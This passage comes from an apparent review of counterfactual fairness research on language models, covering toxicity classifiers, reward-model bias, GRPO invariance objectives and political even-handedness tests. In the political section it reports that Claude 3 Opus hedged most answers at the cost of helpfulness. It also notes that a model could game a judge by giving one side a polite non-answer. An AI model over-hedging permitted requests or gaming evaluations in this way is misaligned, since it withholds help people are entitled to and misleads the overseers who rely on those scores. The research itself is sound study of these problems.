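Augmentation barely helped, and on a set of artificial non-toxic sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Pairing nearly eliminated the gap for the words it trained on. Blindness gave the two example sentences equal scores but wrongly rated both as probably toxic.

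The held-out words are the most direct evidence of superficial learning. Pairing reduced the gap by 99% for trained words but by only 16% for held-out words. The classifier had mostly learned to ignore a list of words, so people whose identity was not on the list benefited little.

### Swaps that change the right answer

All the methods kept overall performance almost constant, with an area under the curve (a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks examples) of 0.962 to 0.964. But the methods that closed the gap also missed more toxic comments that mentioned an identity. Garg and colleagues looked at 83 toxic comments that the original classifier caught and the strongly paired one missed. In 27 of them, the identity word was part of what made the comment toxic, so swapping it would have changed the correct label. The paired classifier did better on 20 other comments, and in none of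 those was the identity word part of the toxicity.

They had tried to protect such warranted differences by pairing only non-toxic comments, where a swap seldom changes the correct label. But the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had made the model's internal representations of the identity words nearly the same. It can therefore be easier to train a network to ignore a word everywhere than to ignore it only where it should. This would be useful if it extended equal treatment to new kinds of advice, but here it removed differences that the classifier needed.

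The problem is worse for hate speech, because abuse differs from one target group to another. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves the post hateful in the same way, but replacing it with "women" produces a sentence that makes little sense and no longer deserves the same label.

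They used GPT-2 to estimate how likely each sentence is. For every post, they replaced the group term with others from a list of 77 social groups, and kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as likely as the original. They then applied logit pairing to the remaining pairs. GPT-2's own stereotypes are useful for this filtering, because GPT-2 rates a sentence about terrorism as less likely when another group replaces Muslims, so the filter drops that swap.

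On posts from Gab, a social network, the filtered method had an F1 score of 73.3, the same as an unpaired classifier, while pairing only non-hateful posts scored 70.0. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the filtered method scored 82.0, the unpaired classifier 78.5, and pairing only non-hateful posts 77.6. The filtered method also more than halved the difference between groups on neutral template sentences, from 1.99 to 0.87 logits on Gab and from 1.16 to 0.53 on Stormfront.

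So choosing better pairs improved both fairness and accuracy. But the filter is rough. When human annotators chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's hatefulness and likelihood, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also count smaller differences on stereotyped sentences as an improvement. These differences fell from 2.22 to 0.75 logits on Gab, but the measure can't distinguish warranted differences from unwarranted ones.

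In medicine, experts can sometimes list the exceptions. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, swaps the patient's gender but excludes cases involving pregnancy or conditions such as ovarian or prostate complaints. No comparable list exists for insults or career advice.

### Names, dialect and other indirect cues

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that, because the original augmentation method made an exception for named people, it could duplicate the stereotypes it was meant to counter. If a text describes Tom and adds "He is a successful and powerful executive", the method leaves "he" unchanged in the copy, so the training data contains the stereotype twice.

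Researchers measured gender associations in word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. In vectors trained on news text, plain augmentation roughly halved the association of maths with men and art with women, from an effect size of 1.32 to 0.67. On a test of careers and family that used first names to signal gender, the effect size was 1.74 before augmentation and 1.79 after. The method weakened the bias for the words it swapped but not for names.

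To fix this, Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones, matching them on how common and how gender-specific they were. They also replaced words in a random half of the documents instead of duplicating every document. The effect on the careers test fell only to 1.45. Stereotyped words clustered much less by gender, but a classifier could still predict which gender most of them had been associated with. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that deleting names from the training data is no better, because real users' texts will still contain them.

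Other cues have no obvious partner. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give "breastfeed" and "uterus" as examples, and add that strict pairs leave out people who are neither men nor women. Religion often shows in customs and clothing. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), a language model prompted to make a comment "not about Muslims" produced one about yarmulkes, the skullcaps that Jewish men wear. Swapping religious labels would not have produced that pair.

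Dialect is harder still because it affects vocabulary, grammar and spelling at once. The nearest evidence comes from speech recognition. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Klumpp and colleagues converted recordings of American speakers into seven foreign accents while keeping each speaker's voice. Training on these recordings improved recognition only for the accents included, and one type of model made more errors on some accents. Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern for held-out identity words, though transcribing accented speech wrongly is a different fault from giving the speaker worse advice.

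### Why the right penalty depends on cause and effect

When nobody can write convincing swaps, developers can compare groups in ordinary data instead. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) analysed two penalties based on such comparisons. The marginal penalty requires predictions to have the same distribution for every value of the attribute. The conditional penalty requires this only among examples with the same true label. When the attribute is race or sex, these requirements are the fairness standards demographic parity and equalised odds, respectively. The two standards are generally incompatible, and Veitch and colleagues proved that the right choice depends on how the data arose.

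In some data, the label causes the text. For example, a film critic's opinion determines the star rating and shapes the review. A model that predicts the rating should not change its answer when "Adam Sandler" becomes "Hugh Grant", since the actor's name only hints at the genre. Suppose that 70% of the romantic comedies in the data got good ratings and 30% of the horror films did. A perfect model would predict exactly those shares, and the marginal penalty would penalize it for the difference between them. The conditional penalty compares predictions for well-rated films only with predictions for other well-rated films. A perfect model's predictions for these films don't differ by genre, so it incurs no penalty.

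In other data, the text causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. Suppose that only detail makes a review helpful, and that cheerful and gloomy reviews are equally detailed. But book buyers write more cheerfully and vote more generously, so cheerful reviews get more helpful votes. A model that scores reviews on detail alone gives cheerful and gloomy ones the same distribution of scores, so it satisfies the marginal penalty. It fails the conditional penalty because a gloomy review had fewer generous voters. If it still got many helpful votes, it was probably more detailed than a cheerful review with as many, and the model will rightly score it higher.

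The conditional penalty could also be the right one here if the link between tone and votes came from how someone selected the reviews. A developer therefore has to know why the data contains a correlation.

The experiments agreed with the theory. In one, Veitch and colleagues planted a meaningless marker in common words of Amazon reviews and trained BERT to predict the score. Changing the marker flipped 1.4% of predictions under the conditional penalty, the correct one here, and 2.8% under the best marginal penalty. In another test where the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty. The measured gap between groups would still have shrunk, which is direct evidence that a fairness score can improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure gets worse.

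Veitch and colleagues stress that even the right penalty enforces a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. The penalty compares distributions, which can match even if changing an attribute would change individual decisions. For example, a lender's model could approve half of all men and half of all women, making the two distributions identical, but reverse every decision if the applicant's sex changed.

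### Stratified invariance

Most people who use a commercial model cannot retrain it, so they can intervene only when they send it a question. They could rewrite the question with a randomly chosen gender and have the model answer that version. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) shows why this does not guarantee equal treatment of individuals.

Rewriting a text to change the gender can also change other details by chance. If a surgeon's biography mentions a gymnastics medal, one rewrite may keep it and another may turn it into a rowing medal, and the model's answer may depend on the sport. Two people who differ only in gender can therefore get different texts and different answers. Augmentation during training avoids this in theory, because with unlimited data the model is trained on every such variation and learns to ignore gender in all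 of them. When the model is used, it has only one text to work from, and averaging over genders does not remove the other variation.

Cotta and Maddison propose a weaker requirement. Let $S$ be some further information about the case, such as the person's true occupation, and write $q_z(y \mid s)$ for the probability that the model predicts $y$ when the attribute is set to $z$, among cases where $S$ equals $s$. Stratified invariance requires that, for every outcome $y$, every value $s$ and every pair $z, z'$,

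$$q_z(y \mid s) = q_{z'}(y \mid s).$$

If $S$ is empty, the condition requires only equal distributions over the whole population, which the lender's model satisfies. If $S$ contains everything that affects the prediction apart from the attribute, the condition requires that each individual receive the same decision whatever the value of the attribute. If $S$ contains only some of these variables, such as occupation, it requires equal treatment within each occupation, so better treatment of female nurses cannot make up for worse treatment of female surgeons.

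To approximate this, they have the language model remove signs of the attribute from a text, add back a randomly chosen value, and then predict. They repeat this up to three times and take the majority answer. The method reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, including some with GPT-4 Turbo, while the best of six prompts telling the model to be fair reduced it in 14. The average drop in F1 was at most 0.05.

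These were yes-or-no decisions, and the score was the largest gap in any stratum, so gaps could not cancel out. The result is therefore evidence of substantively fairer decisions, at least for groups, though not for every individual. In artificial tests where the researchers controlled all the background factors, adding more of these factors to $S$ generally made more answers match, but never all the answers, probably because the model's rewrites are imperfect.

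### Training for equal sentiment

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made the clearest early attempt to equalise a surface feature of generated text, in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They had GPT-2 continue prompts such as "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times each, and found the continuations were more positive for a baker than for an accountant. They looked for similar differences across 29 occupations, 10 countries and 34 first names.

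Their measure compares whole distributions of sentiment, not just averages. If $S(x)$ is the sentiment of a continuation of prompt $x$, from 0 to 1, the bias is

$$W_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\big|\,P(S(x) > \tau) - P(S(x') > \tau)\,\big|,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Generating thousands of texts at every training step would cost too much, so Huang and colleagues worked with the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it predicts the next words. One version of their penalty pushed the hidden states for the two prompts together. The other used a small classifier that read sentiment from the hidden states, and penalised only differences in that reading. This second version was meant to leave everything else about the occupation intact.

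Both versions reduced the bias as measured by three sentiment classifiers. Human ratings also showed a reduction, with the second version cutting the difference from 0.333 to 0.056 for prompts about a designer and an accountant.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether continuations still fit the prompt, counting those close enough to it in meaning as relevant. The next table gives their results for occupations, using the sentiment penalty on a model trained on news.

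| Weight on the penalty | Perplexity | Relevant continuations | Continuations naming the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 17.7 | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

Perplexity, the usual test of a language model, did not get worse, but the share of relevant continuations fell by half and the share naming the occupation fell by three quarters. The model's output became more even partly because the model wrote less about the person's job. In an extreme case, with a very strong penalty on the hidden states, it wrote almost the same text for a sheriff and a designer, and the text was unrelated to either job.

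With a weight of 10, the same model wrote about people's first names as often as before and its continuations were just as relevant, so the loss was not inevitable. First names carry little information that a text needs to use, unlike occupations and countries. Some of the difference in sentiment was probably warranted, because the countries included Syria and Denmark, and it is reasonable for a model trained on news to write more grimly about a country at war.

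Nobody compared what the two arms said about people, for instance whether the designer came across as less competent than the accountant. The study is direct evidence that equalizing sentiment can reduce relevance, but it only suggests that differences in substance could remain after training. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* that debiased language models do well on familiar patterns of bias but often produce toxic text when a prompt is unlike those patterns.

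## Training free-text answers to match across race and gender

Huang and colleagues equalised the sentiment of generated text but did not check whether its content also became fairer. Demir and colleagues come closest to making that check on a chatbot. They trained a language model with four invariance objectives on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and had judges score the answers for substance as well as tone. With one objective, the model looked fair on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but still treated people differently in its written answers. Another objective seems to have made the advice more equal.

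### The prompts and the model

The dataset contains 2,582 counterfactual pairs, of which 1,636 compare black with white people and 946 compare women with men. The prompts come from public collections of health questions, everyday requests and facts about well-known people. One language model wrote the pairs by adding or changing a few words. A second model checked each pair and labelled whether race or gender should affect the answer.

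| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice with the same depth, tone and assumed ability | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ where the attribute matters | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either adapt to the attribute or ignore it | Advice before a blind date |

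In the dependent pairs, different answers are warranted. These pairs include prompts where race or gender changes a medical risk, where the answer has to name different people, and where the groups have access to different resources.

Demir and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention a person. The fine-tuned model was nearly invariant but not very helpful. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and scoring them with Skywork, an open reward model. They compared the four invariance objectives against a plain GRPO baseline and ran all tests on pairs held out of training.

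### A reward model that prefers tailored answers

Before training, Demir and colleagues checked whether Skywork itself was invariant. They collected answers that contained no racial or gendered words and used Skywork to score each one under both prompts in its pair. The same answer scored higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. The average advantage was about 0.24 points for both, but it depended on which prompt the model had been answering.

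| Advantage for the same answer | Answers to white or male prompts | Answers to black or female prompts |
|---|---|---|
| White prompt over black | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male prompt over female | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Two preferences explain these numbers. One is a constant preference, $c$, for white or male prompts, and the other is a bonus, $b$, that an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. The first column is $c + b$ and the second is $c - b$. For race, $c$ is about 0.24 and $b$ is about 0.09. For gender, $c$ is also about 0.24 and $b$ is about 0.15.

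The constant preference looks worse, but it has no effect on GRPO, which replaces each reward $r_i$ with

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Adding 0.24 to every reward raises $r_i$ and $\bar{r}$ equally, so $z_i$ stays the same. The own-prompt bonus does not cancel, because some of the 16 answers fit the reward model's expectations for the group better than others. GRPO favours those answers separately in each arm, so the answers to the two prompts drift apart.

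Other reward models also react to demographic cues, though not always in the same direction. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I am a woman." to the start of otherwise unchanged answers. A reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred the "woman" version to the plain answer 98.8% of the time, and to the "man" version 90% of the time. Models trained on Reddit data also tended to prefer "I am black" to "I am white", whereas Skywork favours white and male prompts. The underlying language models started with different preferences and converged after training on the same data, so much of the bias probably comes from the data. The test is artificial, since chatbots do not normally state a gender before giving advice.

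Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports statistically significant unfairness between groups in every reward model it tested, although the better models tended to be fairer. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that race and gender also predict the scores reward models give to images.

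One response is to fix the reward model. Kumar and colleagues added random pairs of identity sentences to its training data. Such sentences then affected its accuracy much less, and it performed almost as well as before on ordinary answers. Training with racial sentences also helped with gendered ones, and vice versa, a broader benefit than Garg and colleagues found when they tested held-out identity words. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead builds fairness constraints into the reward model's training objective. Demir and colleagues left Skywork unchanged and modified how GRPO uses its scores.

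Bias can fall after reinforcement learning. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning and found that gender stereotypes linked to users' names were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o-mini before reinforcement learning answered a user named Melissa with a ratio of adults to infants, and a user named Anthony with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model's answer to both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

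The different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement with Demir and colleagues. OpenAI's models started with plenty of bias, and for a question like this one, rewarding correct answers removes the stereotype along with the error. Demir and colleagues' model started with almost none, so a slightly biased reward could only make it worse. The studies also used different measures. Eloundou and colleagues counted harmful stereotypes, while Demir and colleagues' judges also penalised unnecessary remarks about race or gender.

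### Four ways to connect the two arms

Response Matching makes the most literal comparison. It takes an answer $y$ and looks at each position $t$ in it. Given the same text so far, the model has one set of probabilities for the next word under prompt $x$, called $q_t$, and another under prompt $x'$, called $q'_t$. The objective adds the average difference between them to the GRPO loss:

$$L_{\text{match}} = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}\right]$$

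Here $n$ is the number of words in the answer, and $d_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $q_t$ and $q'_t$, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no words in common. The penalty discourages even harmless differences, such as those in pronouns. But it compares next-word distributions only after identical text, so it does not directly compare the two complete answers the model would write.

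The other three objectives compare rewards, so they allow for differences in wording. Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and trains on the average:

$$r^{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\big]$$

The function $\tau$ swaps words such as "she" and "he", turning an answer about a female patient into the same answer about a male one. The objective averages the rewards under the two prompts, so an answer that scores well only under its own prompt gets less credit. However, an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 still beats one with rewards of 5 and 5, because its average is 6. The objective also doesn't compare the model's answers to the two prompts.

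Reward Expectation Matching does make that comparison. If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average rewards of the answers to the two prompts, it minimises

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2.$$

In practice, it adjusts the reward for each answer. Apart from a small correction to the averages, the new rewards are

$$z_i - \alpha(\bar{r} - \bar{r}')(r_i - \bar{r}) \quad\text{and}\quad z'_i + \alpha(\bar{r} - \bar{r}')(r'_i - \bar{r}').$$

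Suppose the man's answers average 6, the woman's average 4, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value that Demir and colleagues used. An 8-point answer to the man then loses 0.4 points, and a 6-point answer to the woman gains 0.4. The objective therefore closes the gap partly by discouraging the man's best answers. Only the ordinary reward, which remains in both formulas, encourages better answers to both.

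The reward model also scores different prompts on different scales. Skywork gives an identical answer about 0.24 points more under the male prompt, so equal answers produce a score gap that training is then meant to close. The two averages would match only if answers to the female prompt were somewhat better than answers to the male prompt.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes this problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. With $y$ standing for answers to $x$ and $y'$ for answers to $x'$, it minimises

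$$L^{\tau}_{\text{exp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

The first term compares the score of the man's answers, rewritten to refer to a woman, with the score of the woman's own answers, both under her prompt. The second term does the reverse. Any constant difference in scores between the two prompts now cancels out.

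This loss is zero if the two arms give the same answers apart from the swapped words, but it can also be zero if they give different advice that earns the same average reward.

### Matching word probabilities and writing different answers

Demir and colleagues tested the trained models on forced-choice tests, including BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions to look for stereotypes, and DiscrimEval, which uses yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They also used questions from Wang and colleagues' Difference Awareness benchmark, only some of which require equal treatment.

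Three judges graded each free-text answer from 0 to 4 on four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same if the attribute changed, whether the answer assumes the same ability, whether the tone is neutral, and whether it avoids irrelevant comments about race or gender. The final score is out of 100.

Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests but trailed substantially in free text. One of its pairs was about the role of a "male change management executive" and a "female change management executive". The model's next-word probabilities for the two diverged by an average of only 0.00685, about 1% of the maximum. Both answers were numbered lists of five duties, but they described different jobs.

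The man's duties included managing risk, running workshops and measuring performance. The woman's included being a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion", training managers in gender sensitivity, and tracking "gender-specific KPIs". The first answer explained why gender doesn't matter in the role, while the second credited women with better listening skills and stronger empathy. The pair scored 26.56, the judges' score for the worse of the two answers.

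Even such a small divergence can allow very different answers. Suppose that, at every word, the model has a 2% chance of starting a remark about gender under the female prompt and no chance under the male prompt. If the probabilities are otherwise the same, the divergence is about 0.007 per word, almost exactly the reported figure. Yet the chance that a 200-word answer contains at least one such remark is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%, whereas in a yes-or-no test the difference has only one word in which to appear. After such a remark, the model also continues from a different text, which can make the answers diverge further.

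The same thing happened when a white user and a black user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The divergence was 0.00524. Both answers recommended budgeting, automatic transfers and an emergency fund, but only the white user's mentioned employers' pension contributions, finding other sources of income, and clearing high-interest debt. A larger share of the black user's answer went to black-led institutions, mentors and encouragement. One pair of samples cannot establish how often the model leaves out such advice, but these two answers differ substantially in content as well as tone.

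These results are direct evidence that a model can satisfy an invariance measure and still give people different answers. The finished answers also differed in wording, which anyone comparing them would have noticed, so this is not quite an example of matching style hiding unequal substance. Demir and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.2645 between the executive answers themselves, far above the figure for next-word probabilities.

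BBQ was even less informative. Every trained model, including the one trained with plain GRPO, showed less stereotyping than the starting model on BBQ's ambiguous questions. But in free text, plain GRPO lowered scores on all four of the judges' criteria. A developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that plain GRPO had made the model fairer.

### Evidence that the advice improved

All five versions reached a similar reward on held-out prompts that mentioned no demographic group, so the invariance objectives had little effect on general quality. Their written answers differed much more. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching had the highest judge score, and its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary comments or disclaimers rather than different advice.

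In one pair of prompts, users asked how to help a white or black grandmother find a plan under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. After plain GRPO, the model wrote that the black grandmother needed "culturally competent" support and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". After transformed matching, it gave both users ordinary practical advice, such as using official websites and checking the costs of the current plan. The pair scored 95.31 after transformed matching and 46.88 after plain GRPO.

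Reward Symmetrization also reduced stereotypes, but left some serious differences in substance. When a man asked about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, the model explained when each would suit him. When a woman asked the same question, it added that women often prefer fixed rates and called them "a safer choice", citing women's lower average incomes and more frequent career interruptions, although she had mentioned neither her income nor her career. Demir and colleagues suggest that this objective encourages demographic commentary because such commentary can score well under both prompts.

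With ordinary Reward Expectation Matching, the model still sometimes changed the advice or brought up diversity and inclusion for only one group, so comparing rewards under the same prompt seems to matter.

The improvement is evidence that invariance training can match more than the surface of answers. The advice became more similar even though the training signal was a single quality score that didn't rate advice separately. One likely reason is that the reward model scored tailored answers higher or lower because of their content, so equalising the rewards also discouraged the tailoring.

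Even after transformed matching, the reward model scored a group's own answers 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than those written for the other group. In the starting model, the two sets of scores had been nearly equal.

### Keeping the differences that matter

A model that ignored race and gender completely would fail on the dependent pairs. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that mixed invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts. They applied Reward Symmetrization or transformed matching only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for all other prompts.

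For the dependent pairs, the judges scored whether an answer used the attribute well, showed sound judgement about when it mattered, and kept an appropriate tone. The overall score fell under plain GRPO but stayed near its starting level under both invariance objectives. All the trained models used relevant demographic information better than the starting model did, with little difference between them. On invariant pairs, transformed matching again produced the largest gains in substance and tone.

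On forced-choice questions, invariance was less reliably limited to the cases where it belonged. Plain GRPO and Reward Symmetrization became more accurate on Difference Awareness questions that require different treatment, but transformed matching remained less accurate than both. Some of the invariance had apparently spread to these cases. The same problem was stronger in Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier.

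The labels on the agnostic pairs are less open to dispute, since a model may acceptably adapt its answer or not. Both invariance objectives beat plain GRPO on these pairs, whether the judges used the criteria for invariant answers or for dependent ones.

### Unequal decisions and limited judges

The results on DiscrimEval were less encouraging. For each scenario, Demir and colleagues compared the log odds of a "yes" across race and gender. These log odds are the same quantity as the logit in Garg and colleagues' penalty. When training used only invariant pairs, every objective slowed the growth of the gap, but none prevented it. With mixed training, the gap ended at the same level under plain GRPO, Reward Symmetrization and transformed matching.

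So the method that produced the fairest written advice was no fairer than ordinary training on yes-or-no decisions. This matters because loan approval is a substantive outcome by any definition. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because raising the chance of a yes from 95% to 98% changes the log odds by about as much as raising it from 50% to 72%, though the second change would affect many more applicants. A larger $\alpha$ reduced the gap when training used only invariant pairs, but at 0.2 it also lowered the general reward and the judges' scores for written answers.

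The judges are another weak point. On the starting model's answers to invariant pairs, all three gave the same score 81% of the time, but most of those scores were near the maximum, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.26. Demir and colleagues take the median of the three judges' scores and average over many answers, which reduces random errors but not mistakes that all three judges share.

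A more basic limitation is that each judge saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine the other. This works when an answer contains an obvious clue, such as a remark about women's empathy, but works poorly for the earlier loan example, in which the chatbot advised the man to apply now and the woman to wait a year. Waiting is reasonable advice on its own, so a judge who saw only the woman's answer couldn't tell that the man had been advised differently.

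The overall score can also be high even when an answer fails on substance. The rubric gives an answer that relies on a stereotype at most 1 out of 4 for substance, but with full marks on the other three criteria, that answer can still score 81 out of 100. The woman's mortgage answer is an example, since its pair scored 68.75, higher than the savings pair. Demir and colleagues also report a separate substance score, which improved, but it comes from the same judges.

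Transformed matching clearly reduced the visible signs of unequal treatment, and probably reduced differences in advice as well. Comparing many answers to each prompt side by side would show how much those differences shrank. The results come from one small model and one reward model, and cover only explicit mentions of two races and two genders. The word swap $\tau$ does not change names, so it cannot remove the cues they carry.

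### Training towards a neutral answer

Some methods compare each answer with a neutral reference instead of with the answer for another demographic group. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024) has a stronger model answer a medical question without demographic details, then uses that answer as the reference for versions that include them. This can give everyone good advice if the reference is good and the details are irrelevant. By contrast, *BiasGRPO* (2026) trains on a learned bias score, and Demir and colleagues point out that this score is computed for each answer in isolation.

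Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, show how a neutral reference can go wrong. They asked models to rate teachers from classroom transcripts and added irrelevant details, such as the teacher's experience. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward model. In one version of the training, the favoured answer was the rating the model gave without the extra detail. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

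| Training | Rating gap between flattering and unflattering details | Correlation with expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning on expert ratings | 1.20 | 0.29 |
| DPO towards the neutral rating | 0.00 | None, as all ratings were identical |
| DPO on reasoning, plus expert ratings | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The third method achieved perfect invariance by giving every teacher the same rating, so good teaching no longer earned a better one. Fine-tuning on expert ratings alone made the model more accurate but much more biased. Nam and Demszky's method, in the last row, trains the model to prefer the reasoning it wrote when it wasn't shown the irrelevant detail, and uses expert ratings to keep the scores informative. Across four models, it reduced bias by 84% on average and improved the correlation with experts by 52%, though the correlations remained low.

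The training used only details about experience, and the benefit carried over well to related details such as qualifications, but less reliably to race and gender. The gap between ratings of a white woman and a black man shrank in three of the four models but grew from 0.11 to 0.24 points in the fourth. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found a related problem when it used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models. Their overall BBQ results improved, but separating the results by question type showed that bias had worsened for some attributes the training had not targeted.

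## Training political answers to match across opposing sides

Demir and colleagues had judges grade one answer at a time, so the judges had to imagine the other. Tests of political bias usually show the judge both answers, which makes unequal effort much easier to notice. But the two requests in a political test differ in substance. Replacing "woman" with "man" leaves a career question otherwise unchanged, whereas gun control and gun rights each have their own arguments and evidence. Someone therefore has to decide how alike the two answers should be.

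### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing positions. The requests include persuasive essays, funny stories, and questions about what research supports a view.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least one half. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation released with the test, the judge compares arguments on their evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations on their thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. The test is therefore meant to cover substance, so a model that defends one side in three detailed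 paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points should fail.

Among the models of late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude towards written character traits, including that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also gives Claude a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that asks for even-handedness. Claude's scores are for finished models with this prompt in place, so they don't measure how much the training contributed.

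As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. As with Demir and colleagues' judges, much of this agreement is due to chance, because most pairs pass. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for the two models, which implies chance agreement of about 82%, since $(0.92 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.55$.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreements. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do the task, for example because it only acknowledged that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers helped but one had noticeably deeper arguments and better evidence. Claude failed both kinds of pair. So a judge can mistake a helpful tone for help even when it has both answers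 and a rubric about substance. If developers used such a judge as a training reward, a model could score well while giving one side only a polite reply in place of the help it gave the other.

### Covert bias and two shortcuts

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for subtler differences. One of their examples is the sentence "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims". Swapping the two halves gives the same facts but leaves a better impression of the speaker. They call this kind of slant covert political bias, because each answer looks defensible by itself and the pattern appears only across many answers.

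Their examples include some large differences too. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a ten-point critique of the religion's institutions, history and teachings. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and instead criticised particular laws and extremist movements.

Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. For every subject, they ask the model to explain how good, bad, right or wrong it is, using five different phrasings. This gives 1,000 pairs of answers, which they score in two ways:

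- For **Sentiment Consistency**, a judge reads both answers and looks for unequal use of 38 manipulation techniques. It then rates the pair as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- For **Helpfulness Consistency**, a judge reads each answer separately and rates it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

The first name is misleading because the measure covers a good deal of substance as well as tone. The 38 techniques include cherry-picking facts, leaving out context, and demanding more proof from one side, whereas Huang and colleagues' sentiment classifiers measured only how positive a text was.

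Phan and colleagues use two measures because a model could score well on either one by taking a shortcut. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but is unhelpful to both. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, came close to doing this. Its Sentiment Consistency of 48.6% was the highest of any commercial model they tested, but its Helpfulness Consistency was only 24.4%.

The other shortcut is to argue wholeheartedly for whatever the user requests. Phan and colleagues expect such a model to be helpful but to score badly on Sentiment Consistency, because each answer is manipulative. It isn't clear that their test would penalize it, because the judge looks for differences between the two answers, and a model that attacks socialism and capitalism equally harshly has treated them the same. The Center for AI Safety's *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a newsletter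 summary of the work, describes the danger as exaggerated arguments "for all subjects equally".

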